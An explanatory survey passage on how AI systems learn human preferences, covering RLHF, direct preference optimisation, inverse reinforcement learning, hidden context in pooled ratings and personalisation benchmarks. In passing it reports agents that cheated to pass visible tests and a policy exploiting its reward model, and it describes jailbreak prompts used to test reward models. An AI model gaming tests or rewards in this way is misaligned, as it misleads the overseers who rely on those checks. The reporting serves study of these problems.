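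The labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, which is a utility gap of about 1.7 by the Bradley–Terry formula. When GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples, they preferred InstructGPT's answers in 71% of comparisons. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training made the model worse at some standard language tests, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training recovered most of the loss.

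These results show that a fairly small number of judgements can change a model's behaviour a great deal. It is less clear whose preferences the model learned. The labellers had to guess what the people who wrote the prompts meant. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by labellers whose judgements it had not been trained on. Separately hired labellers, who had provided no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the original group did, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the original 40 labellers. But Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and a response that such a group approves of may still be inaccurate or bad for the user.

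### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF is cumbersome because it involves training several models and generating new responses throughout the last step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train the language model directly on the comparisons.

They start from the objective with the drift penalty, which has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

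The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward. Z(x) rescales them so that they add up to one. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response, so the formula looks useless. But it can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

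The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x), which is the same for both responses to a prompt, cancels. In the example with λ = 1, response B went from 20% to 40% and response A from 80% to 60%. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is about 0.7 for B and −0.3 for A. These differ by 1, the reward gap that the example began with. A trained language model therefore already contains a reward function, in the differences between its probabilities and those of the model it started from.

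Direct preference optimisation puts this difference into the reward model's loss:

−log σ(λ log[π(winner)/π_start(winner)] − λ log[π(loser)/π_start(loser)])

Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the model ranks the rejected response higher. Without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method matched or beat RLHF at summarising text and answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also credits it with more stable training. However, the method still assumes that people choose as Bradley and Terry described. The basic version also uses only comparisons between the starting model's responses, which contain little evidence about responses that only a much-changed model would give. In Pong, comparisons from early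 in training missed part of the goal, though there the policy was exploiting a separate reward model.

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and developers of current chatbots and agents generally combine them with AI feedback and automatic checks. In AI feedback, a language model compares the responses. Rafailov and colleagues mention work in which people wrote only a rubric for qualities such as harmlessness, and a model applied it. An automatic check needs no judge because it bases the reward on whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Such checks suit coding and mathematics, but someone still has to judge a letter of condolence. A check is also a written goal and has the same gaps as other written goals. The agents in Vaid's experiment, for example, cheated to pass visible tests.

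### Corrections, instructions and the off switch

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to all the kinds of feedback that they treat as choices. The probability that a person gives a particular piece of feedback is proportional to exp(reward/β), where the reward is that of what the machine would then do. For the inbox assistant, the options and their meanings might look like this:

| What the owner does | What she could have done | What each option means for the assistant |
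|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two proposed clean-ups | Picked the other | Carry out that clean-up |
| Sorts fifty messages herself | Sorted them in any other way | Sort them that way |
| Moves one message off the delete list | Made any other change, or none | Adjust the list to fit, including similar messages |
| Stops the assistant halfway | Let it finish | Keep the work done so far and do nothing more, or complete the job |
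| Says "Keep anything from the bank" | Said something else | Do any clean-up that fits the words |
| Writes a reward function for it | Written a different one | Behave as that function would make it behave in the cases she tested |

In the fourth row, suppose the assistant puts 90% on the clean-up going well, which would make finishing worth 1 more to her than stopping, and 10% on it being a disaster, which would make finishing worth 5 less. She stops it. With β = 1, she would do that with probability 0.27 if the clean-up were going well and 0.99 if it were a disaster, so the assistant's probability of a disaster rises from 10% to 29%.

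A machine can infer some of what an instruction leaves out by treating the instruction as a choice. For example, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, and the robot can take that into account. Similarly, the machine can treat a handwritten reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind, and stay uncertain about other situations. This partly addresses the gaps in written goals, because the machine no longer assumes that whatever the designer left out has no value.

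A system can also combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own β, since the owner may sort messages carefully but click carelessly. In simulations reported in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot arm learned more about a task from demonstrations and comparisons together than from demonstrations alone. A Bayesian method that relied on a list of the relevant features did at least as well as the study's flexible reward model when the list was complete, but the flexible model was better suited to tasks where the list was missing a feature.

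The kind of feedback a person gives is also a choice, and it gives evidence of what they want. If they could have corrected one line of a list but stopped the whole job instead, a correction was probably not enough. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine with the wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### Reading a room

People also leave evidence of their preferences in the places where they live. In an example from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice sends a robot to a door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot has never seen her act, but it can see that the vase is intact, which is evidence that she doesn't want it broken.

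For each possible reward function, the algorithm calculates how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state by adding up the probabilities of every sequence of actions that leads to that state. Suppose half of her convenient routes run through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would survive one crossing with probability 1/2 and ten crossings with probability about 1 in 1,000. If she did care, it would almost certainly survive all ten. An intact vase in a busy room is therefore strong evidence that she cares about it.

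The team tested the algorithm in small simulated worlds. In one, it avoided the vase. In another, after observing apples in a basket beside some trees, it harvested more without being instructed to. A world with a toy train showed the algorithm's advantage over simply telling a robot to change as little as possible. The train needed fresh batteries to keep running, and one of the two batteries was already gone. Robots penalized for side effects left the last battery alone and let the train stop, unless their instructions mentioned the train. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and supplied the battery.

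For these tests, the researchers described the relevant features by hand and told the robot exactly how its world worked. Simulating every possible past is also only feasible in very simple worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the full calculation with neural networks that learned to work backwards through a person's actions. The resulting system could reproduce a specific skill in a more realistic physics simulator after seeing a single moment of it.

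In one test of the original algorithm, a vase stood directly in the robot's path but far from any route Alice would have taken to her goal. She would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm could not infer her preferences from its condition, and the robot walked into the vase and broke it.

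## When do choices fail to show what a person wants?

The robot broke the vase because Alice's behaviour contained no evidence about it. In other cases there is plenty of evidence, but it fits several accounts of what a person wants, and more evidence of the same kind doesn't show which one is right.

### One behaviour, opposite wants

Noisily rational choice is an assumption about how people turn their wants into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a system could infer without any such assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skills, habits and biases. The system observes only the behaviour that the two produce together.

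Suppose the owner of the inbox always keeps receipts and deletes newsletters. At least four descriptions of her fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep receipts and lose newsletters | She picks the best option |
| To lose receipts and keep newsletters | She picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | She keeps receipts and deletes newsletters regardless of what she wants |
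| To do exactly what she does, for its own sake | She picks whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

These descriptions predict the same actions, so watching her for another ten years would not show which is correct. But an assistant that believed she wanted to lose her receipts would delete them. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

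When many explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description. With only a few extra characters, a program that describes someone choosing the best option can instead describe someone with the opposite wants choosing the worst. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so we can't use simplicity to decide which is right.

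Choosing the simplest description may even favour the absurd ones. Any description that fits her behaviour can generate it with one more instruction, "run the planner on the reward function", so her behaviour can't be much more complex than the simplest description that fits. A short program can also turn her behaviour into the description in which she wants nothing, so that description must be close to the simplest. A sensible description of a real person also has to include her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that such details make sensible descriptions more complex than absurd ones. They also note that the measure of complexity depends on the programming language, and that someone could contrive a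 language in which the sensible description was shortest.

### Assumptions that narrow the options

People often agree about what someone else wants. If a colleague deletes a receipt and then swears, most people would probably infer that she deleted it by mistake. From this agreement, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a few of them, plus enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

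Economists face the same problem and also solve it with assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research on professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that the server's reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, they could infer how servers believed their choice of serve affected their chances of winning. This works because hardly anyone doubts that a professional wants to win, but nobody can be as sure what the owner of an inbox wants.

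Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more general assumption, called resource rationality, that many apparent mistakes are sensible ways to save time and mental effort. Habits, for example, spare people the effort of planning. On this view, someone is very unlikely to pick the worst option reliably, since finding it would take as much thought as choosing well. A system could also give more weight to decisions that people took longer to make. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the related idea that biases were efficient in our ancestors' environments. They thought this idea was extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

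A more modest approach uses what psychologists already know about particular biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes treating comparisons as noisier when a cognitive bias probably distorted the rater's judgement, so that the reward model learns less from them. This still requires someone to know which comparisons are likely to be biased.

Even when a bias is well understood, a person's choices can fail to show what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. But people often take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, while preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Psychologists model this as hyperbolic discounting, in which the first day of delay matters far more than the thirty-first. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement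 Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of people who discount this way generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses people who learn from experience but misperceive some of it. For example, a woman choosing between cafés might get a good lunch on half of her visits to one of them but remember 40% of its bad lunches as good, so it seems good to her 70% of the time. If she misremembers the other cafés in the same way, her visits will follow exactly the same pattern as those of someone who remembers perfectly and has better cafés to choose from. A system that sees just where she eats can only guess which of the two she is, but one that can also act has another source of evidence.

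Suppose instead that she has confirmation bias, and dismisses more bad lunches the surer she is that a café is good. The system could arrange a run of bad lunches at her favourite café. Someone with an accurate memory would eventually stop going there, but she would probably keep returning. Biechy and colleagues prove that if she starts out confident enough, the designer can distinguish the two cases with as little error as they like by making the run long enough. The test can fail when the misperception doesn't depend on her beliefs. It also requires giving people bad results on purpose, which limits where anyone could use it.

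### Hidden context and pooled comparisons

Developers usually fit a reward model to the judgements of many people, which adds a separate problem because the learner doesn't see everything that affected each judgement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these unseen influences hidden context. They include who the rater was, which instructions she was following, what day it was, and any slip or bias, such as a weakness for flattery.

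In one hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, using its customers' comparisons of responses. Most of the customers have high incomes and prefer responses that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This slightly improves the advice for most students, but a poorer student may never find out how she could afford college.

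The mathematics of the reward model explains this. If a response wins more often than the model predicts, raising its score reduces the loss. Training therefore adjusts the scores until each response's predicted wins match its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

Here r is the model's score, p(a, c) is the share of people who choose a over c, and both sums run over every other response c. The left side increases with r(a), so responses that win more often overall get higher scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Their proof assumes unlimited data and that all pairs are compared equally often. *Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the rule as counting how many alternatives each option beats.

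A Borda count doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A by 1, 40% prefer response B by 5, and everyone chooses consistently. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But A's average advantage in utility is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

so B is better on average by 1.4. If the minority preferred B by only 0.5, A would be better on average by 0.4, and the comparisons would be exactly the same. No algorithm that sees only these comparisons can be right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general version: even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which option has the higher average utility.

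In this example, less consistent people would be easier to learn from. With β = 1, the majority would pick A 73% of the time, while the minority, who care more, would pick it less than 1% of the time. A would win only 44% of comparisons, and the reward model would correctly score B higher. If the minority preferred B by 0.5, A would correctly win, with 59% of comparisons.

The noise in people's choices gives only limited information about how strong their preferences are, because the logistic curve flattens. A preference of strength 5 and one of strength 50 produce almost the same choices. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility can be lost as a result when each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Suppose everyone makes a single comparison with little noise, at β = 0.1 (β = 10 in the paper, which uses the inverse). Then for any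 training method, there is some population to which it gives only about a fifth of the best achievable average utility. RLHF's guarantee is weaker, and becomes much worse once a limit on drifting from the starting model is included. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a majority of comparisons, comes close to the best possible guarantee. These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose much less.

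Average utility isn't obviously the right standard either. It requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and it gives great influence to people whose feelings are extreme. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. They also show that the Borda count and average utility rank options in the same order when the hidden context affects every option's utility in the same random way. A tired rater's mistakes may roughly meet this condition, but the grant example doesn't, because income matters much more for some responses than for others.

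Raters can also exploit the rule. Someone who ranks B first, A second and C last can help B by claiming to prefer C to A, since this lowers the count of B's main rival.

### Close, hidden or divided

An even split between two responses looks like a tie to a reward model. The hidden context results show that it could instead mean that people disagree strongly. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds that one response may be much better in a way that raters don't notice, such as when the other contains a subtle error. Xing calls the first of these comparisons "hard because close" and the other "hard because hidden", and models a rater's choice as

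log odds = default + attention × difference in value

The default covers habits such as favouring the first response or a familiar format. Comparisons alone can't separate these three quantities. Halving attention also roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two responses is better.

When raters' attention is uneven, a reward model can rank the wrong response first even if most raters choose the better response in every pair. Suppose A is the best of three responses, B is second and C is last. A is long and technical, so raters find it hard to compare with the others. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. A's average win rate is 60%, but B's is (40% + 88%)/2 = 64%, so the reward model ranks B first.

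If a single set of scores explained people's choices, the log odds around a loop from A to B to C and back to A would add up to zero. Here they add up to about 2. Xing found a similar mismatch, larger than chance would explain, in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. No single set of scores could fit those votes exactly. Attention is only one possible cause of the mismatch.

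Better data can resolve some of this. Raheja and Pochhi report that people need to rank at least three responses before a learner can identify the mix of preferences in a group. For example, suppose half the raters in one group rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Both groups split evenly on every pair, so only full rankings show that the natural compromise is B in the first group and A in the second.

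*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill, 2025) measured strength of preference by collecting 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better response. Training on these judgements as well as comparisons gave better results than training on comparisons alone, because the model could prioritise fixing a serious factual error over polishing the style of another answer. But willingness to pay is a flawed measure in the grant example, because the students who most need the information have the least money.

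As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range is a sign that hidden context matters. They trained reward models on a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, such as a request for an encyclopaedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. One version of the new method, which judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, did so for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks came from using the low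 end of the range, because the same model scored the harmful answer higher for 32% of prompts when it used average scores.

### Choosing the context, then judging within it

A range of scores can show that people disagree, but not which response suits the person asking. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues try to make the missing context explicit. If asked why the sky is blue, a chatbot could explain how light scatters or say "Imagine a flashlight", and the better answer depends on whether a physics student or a five-year-old is asking. The researchers cite evidence that raters agree only about 65% of the time when comparing responses, and suggest that many comparisons have no right answer until someone supplies a context.

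Their method first chooses a context and then judges the responses within it. They show that the error in the estimated gap between two responses can't exceed

Σ p(z) |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

where p(z) is the probability of context z, Δ(z) is how much better one response is in that context, and hats mark the model's estimates. The left sum measures errors in judging within a context, and the right sum measures errors in choosing the context.

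For example, suppose 70% of the people asking about the sky are children, for whom the flashlight answer is better by 2, and 30% are students, for whom it is worse by 3. On average, it is better by 0.5. A model that assumes equal numbers of each, with gaps of +2 for children and −2 for students, will estimate an average of 0. Its judging error is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and its context error is 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. The actual error of 0.5 is within the total of 1.1, most of which comes from the model's wrong assumption about who is asking.

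A more detailed context makes it easier to judge which response is better, but choosing the right context becomes harder. At the extreme, the context could specify the better response, and choosing the context would then be as hard as writing the answer.

To test judging, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to create over 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. People checking a sample agreed with at least 95% of the labels. The team then trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters mainly on such examples. The table gives the percentage of preferences that it predicted correctly before and after this training:

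| Test | Before, no context | Before, with context | After, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal examples, context states what matters | 51.0 | 86.7 | 98.5 |
| Reversal examples, context describes a situation | 51.0 | 74.9 | 96.2 |
| Another team's context-dependent examples | 51.6 | 67.9 | 78.7 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 guesses the context | 77.6 | 79.3 | 78.1 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 guesses after seeing the vote | 77.6 | 85.9 | 90.9 |

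The model judged very well when it had the right context, but on real votes a guessed context barely helped. The high score in the last row may be inflated, because a context written by someone who has seen the vote can partly give away the answer. Still, the results suggest that much of the remaining difficulty is finding out what the person had in mind.

Some models also ignored the context they were given. When told to rate bad responses higher, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 still rated the normally preferred response higher 86.5% of the time on one test, compared with 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo.

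Past choices can supply some of the missing context. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play five invented users and then write a profile of each from some of that user's choices. The trained model predicted 53% of these users' preferences without a profile, 64% with a profile based on two choices, 76% with one based on 32, and 80% with the true profile. Real people are probably less consistent than these invented users.

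### Should a system aim at preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference for more context to reveal. They call preference a "thin" concept because it describes how someone ranks options but not why. People construct their rankings from reasons and values, often when a choice comes up. An assistant that knows only that a woman kept her father's last emails can't tell what she would want done with his shopping lists. It can make a better guess if it knows she kept the emails because they sound like him.

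Her preferences may also be uninformed. A system could then aim at what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this approach when her preferences change because she learns something, but point out that values can change in other ways. She might take up painting in order to come to love it, or lower her hopes to fit oppressive circumstances. Her later self isn't simply a better-informed version of her earlier one, so more information doesn't settle which of them the system should serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the related problem that if we judge systems only by how well they satisfy expressed preferences, we can't distinguish one that respects people from one that has shaped what they want, as a video feed might.

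Some preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not consider them equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward functions are reasonable for narrower decisions, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually trade one value against another.

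Their alternative target, the standards of a good assistant, gives guidance even when she has no settled preference. An assistant helping with the move abroad would set out the facts, admit that it doesn't know which country is better for her, and leave the decision to her. It would also refuse to harm other people on her behalf. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. A rater who judges whether a response follows instructions applies a standard, and may have no personal use for the response. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts this reading, and adds that a model trained on such judgements keeps to the standards of the time when developers collected its training data.

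The best defence of preferences begins with respect for people's own choices. The woman deciding whether to emigrate has to live with the result, and she knows things about her life that the people who write an assistant's standards don't. If those people may set her preferences aside whenever they consider them poorly formed, they have a great deal of power over her. Standards can also be oppressive, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge about social norms. And her preferences can go beyond immediate wants: she can prefer that an assistant question her when she is angry, or hold her to a plan she made last month. A system that follows preferences can take these into account without anyone else deciding what is good for her.

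A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports the same side when a system serves many people. It assumes that everyone's preferences, and the system's, obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Under these assumptions, the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions. A system that obeys the axioms but aims at anything else will therefore sometimes go against a unanimous preference. Critics can reject the axioms, since incomplete preferences violate them, but they then need another account of how the system should weigh one person's interests against another's.

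The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as evidence of people's values, and the assistant they recommend still has to learn what each user prefers. Defenders of preferences can agree that it should leave a hard choice to the user. The disagreement matters most when she has made the choice and the assistant's standards imply that she is wrong. Calling her choice a mistake requires an assumption about what she really wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that her behaviour alone can't justify that assumption. When a decision mainly affects her and she has had time to think about it, her judgement is usually the better guide. The case for deferring to her is much weaker if the decision harms other people, or if the system helped create the preference it is following.

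## How does a system work out what a request leaves unsaid?

An assistant can respect its user's decision only if it knows what she decided, and she rarely states all of it. Suppose the owner of the inbox types, "Can you get rid of the newsletters?" Almost anyone would read this as a request, although "Yes" would answer the literal question of whether the assistant can do it. They would also assume she means the newsletters she receives, not the one she writes for her running club.

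Programmers were working on a simple version of this problem long before language models. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Warren Teitelman wrote DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a package that became a well-known part of the Interlisp programming system in the 1970s. When a programmer mistyped a command, most systems stopped with an error message, but DWIM worked out which command she had probably intended and carried on, sometimes after checking with her. Teitelman and his colleague Larry Masinter thought that a system should not interrupt people to make them fix a mistake when the correction was obvious.

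Critics complained that DWIM was tuned to Teitelman's own typing mistakes, and renamed it "Do What Teitelman Means". A guess about what someone means depends on assumptions about that person, so a system that works well for its designer may misinterpret other users.

### Why these words and not others?

Suppose the owner writes, "You can delete some of the newsletters." Strictly speaking, this is true even if she would be happy to lose them all. But most people would conclude that she wants to keep a few, because otherwise she would have said "all".

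The rational speech acts model, from cognitive science, turns this reasoning into a calculation. Suppose the two possible meanings, "all may go" and "a few must stay", each start with a probability of 50%, and she can say either "some" or "all".

1. Imagine a literal listener, who rules out only the meanings that the words contradict. "All" tells this listener that all may go. "Some" fits both meanings and leaves them at 50% each.
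2. Imagine a speaker who picks her words in proportion to how likely the literal listener is to understand her. If all may go, "all" succeeds with probability 1 and "some" with probability 0.5, so she says "some" one time in three. If a few must stay, only "some" is true, and she always says it.
3. The real listener applies Bayes' rule to that speaker. After hearing "some", the probability that a few must stay is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 75%.

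In the second step, the speaker makes a noisily rational choice between words. The utility of a word is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener understands it, and the noise level, β, is 1. A more careful speaker might have a β of 0.5, which squares those probabilities, from 1 and 0.5 to 1 and 0.25. She would then say "some" only one time in five if all could go, and the listener's 75% would rise to 83%.

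As with other choices, the inference depends on what else she could have said. If she had tapped a ready-made reply containing "some", and there was no reply with "all", her choice of word wouldn't be evidence that she wanted to keep any.

### When people are not trying to teach

This kind of inference assumes that people choose their words or actions to inform the listener. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot wrongly makes that assumption.

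In one illustration, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a woman cross a park where the pavement and the grass are equally good routes. If grass is allowed, a "literal" person, who is simply going somewhere, picks a route at random, while a "pedagogic" person, who wants to teach the robot what is allowed, always takes the grass.

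Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is forbidden, and the woman takes the pavement. If the robot assumes she is literal, the probability rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 67%. If it assumes she is teaching, the probability rises to 100%. A robot that wrongly assumes she is literal is less sure than it could be, and one that wrongly assumes she is teaching may be certain of something false.

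Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where the human and robot share the same payoff, the result when the robot wrongly assumes the person is teaching is never better than when it wrongly assumes the person is literal. The proof compares both mismatches with the case where the person is literal and the robot correctly assumes so. If the person switches to teaching, the result can't get worse, because Milli and Dragan define teaching as behaviour that works at least as well with this robot as literal behaviour does. If instead the robot switches to assuming the person is teaching, the result can't get better, because the robot was already responding to the person in the best possible way.

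They then used data from an experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. One group just played for points, while the other knew that a learner would watch them and try to work out which colours were safe. The robot that assumed people were literal did slightly better even with the second group, although that difference was not statistically significant.

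One reason is that people who try to teach do it inconsistently. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the second group. But in simulations, this mixture lowered the teaching-based robot's accuracy only to 90%, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too. A more realistic model of the group didn't help the robot either. Milli and Dragan show that a model that better predicts what people do can be worse at inferring what they want.

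An assistant that treats every omission as deliberate takes the same risk. If the owner asks it to "archive the newsletters and the calendar invitations", it might infer that she wants to keep her old shipping notices, since she could have mentioned them. But she may have forgotten they were there.

### Inferring preferences from past conversations

Language models rarely carry out these calculations explicitly. They have learned from human writing how people usually fill in gaps. A developer can also adapt a model to one person without changing its parameters, by adding text about that person to the prompt, such as earlier conversations, samples of their writing or a stored profile.

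*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works when a person's preferences depend on the situation. The benchmark has 756 interaction histories, each with eight past conversations and a new request. In one example, a researcher asks for help with papers. She wants to focus on classical methods when she writes with Dr. Chen, because the two have disagreed in the past, and on computational methods when she writes with Dr. Park. She doesn't state this in the new request, so the model has to infer it from her feedback in earlier conversations about the same colleague.

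The researchers split each preference into about three parts and measured precision, the share of what the model inferred that was correct, and recall, the share of the true preference that it found. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a precision of 49% and a recall of 65%. When it received only the conversations that involved the relevant preference, its precision rose to 70% and its recall to 85%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in choosing which conversations to learn from.

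A sample of bad answers supports this. The researchers examined poor inferences from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and found that 86% applied a preference from the wrong context, as if the model had given Dr. Chen's paper the treatment meant for Dr. Park's. Llama 3.1 405B more often ignored the history and guessed from the request alone. The models could usually act on a preference once they had it. When the researchers stated the correct one outright, nine of the ten scored above 8.6 out of 10 for following it.

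These early-2025 models are several generations old, so current ones may do much better. The users were also simulated, and Kim and colleagues designed their histories, which were shorter and tidier than real ones, so that each preference could be inferred.

### Examples or written rules?

A system can keep a written description of a user's preferences instead of rereading every old conversation. The description is shorter, so it takes less computation to read, and the user can more easily see what the system has concluded about her and correct it.

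*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROSE, a method that writes such descriptions of a user's preferences. A language model attempts a task that the user has already done, such as writing an email, and compares its draft with hers. It then revises the description and tries again, up to five times. Finally, it splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and drops any part that her other writing doesn't support.

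The researchers compared PROSE with CIPHER, an earlier method that draws its conclusions in a single step. The table puts their average results on a scale where 0 is writing with no knowledge of the user and 100 is writing with her true preferences:

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Description from CIPHER | 40 |
| Description from PROSE | 73 |
| The user's writing samples themselves | 84 |
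| Description from PROSE and the samples | 88 |

PROSE's reported 33% improvement over CIPHER is a difference of 33 points, from 40 to 73. Most of the benefit of its extra steps came from the repeated drafts, while checking against other samples added less than 2 points. Showing the model the samples themselves worked better on average, but took about ten times as much text. The samples conveyed format especially well, such as the style of a tweet, while descriptions did better on tone, such as being "sharply critical". GPT-4o played the users in these tests, but 16 people who compared the outputs also preferred samples and descriptions together to samples alone, in 69% of cases.

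Written rules did better in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026). Their system, CLIPR, handles requests like "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", where iced tea, water and coffee would all be valid. It first asks the user a few questions and turns her answers into a short numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." It tracks how often she accepts its decisions. If its accuracy drops unusually far, it can ask her another question and propose new rules, but it adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions she has already judged.

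On a set of ambiguous kitchen tasks, CLIPR chose the preferred option 83% of the time. A similar system that kept the raw transcript of its questions and answers did so 64% of the time, and a model with no information about the user did so 50% of the time. In a test of the check on new rules, a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers. CLIPR rejected 12 of its 14 proposed revisions on the kitchen tasks, and its accuracy was 6 percentage points higher than without the check. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR's advantage over the transcript method was clear on familiar kinds of task (84% against 70%) but small on unfamiliar ones (87% against 85%).

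The two sets of results are compatible. CLIPR's benchmarks used preferences that fit easily into a sentence, and the system only had to pick from a list. Much of a person's writing style is hard to put into words, so a writing sample conveys parts of it that a description leaves out.

### How a stored profile goes wrong

Written rules can also remain in use after the situation they came from has changed. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable, and CLIPR's check is meant to catch misunderstandings, so it could interfere when someone's preferences really do change.

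For example, suppose a woman chooses cold drinks 30 times and then, when winter comes, hot drinks 10 times. The old rule, "Always serve drinks cold," gets 30 of the 40 choices right, while "Always serve drinks hot" gets only 10, so the check would reject the new rule. "Serve hot drinks in winter and cold drinks otherwise" would get all 40 right and pass. But if she has given up cold drinks for good because they hurt her teeth, this rule will serve her the wrong drinks once winter ends.

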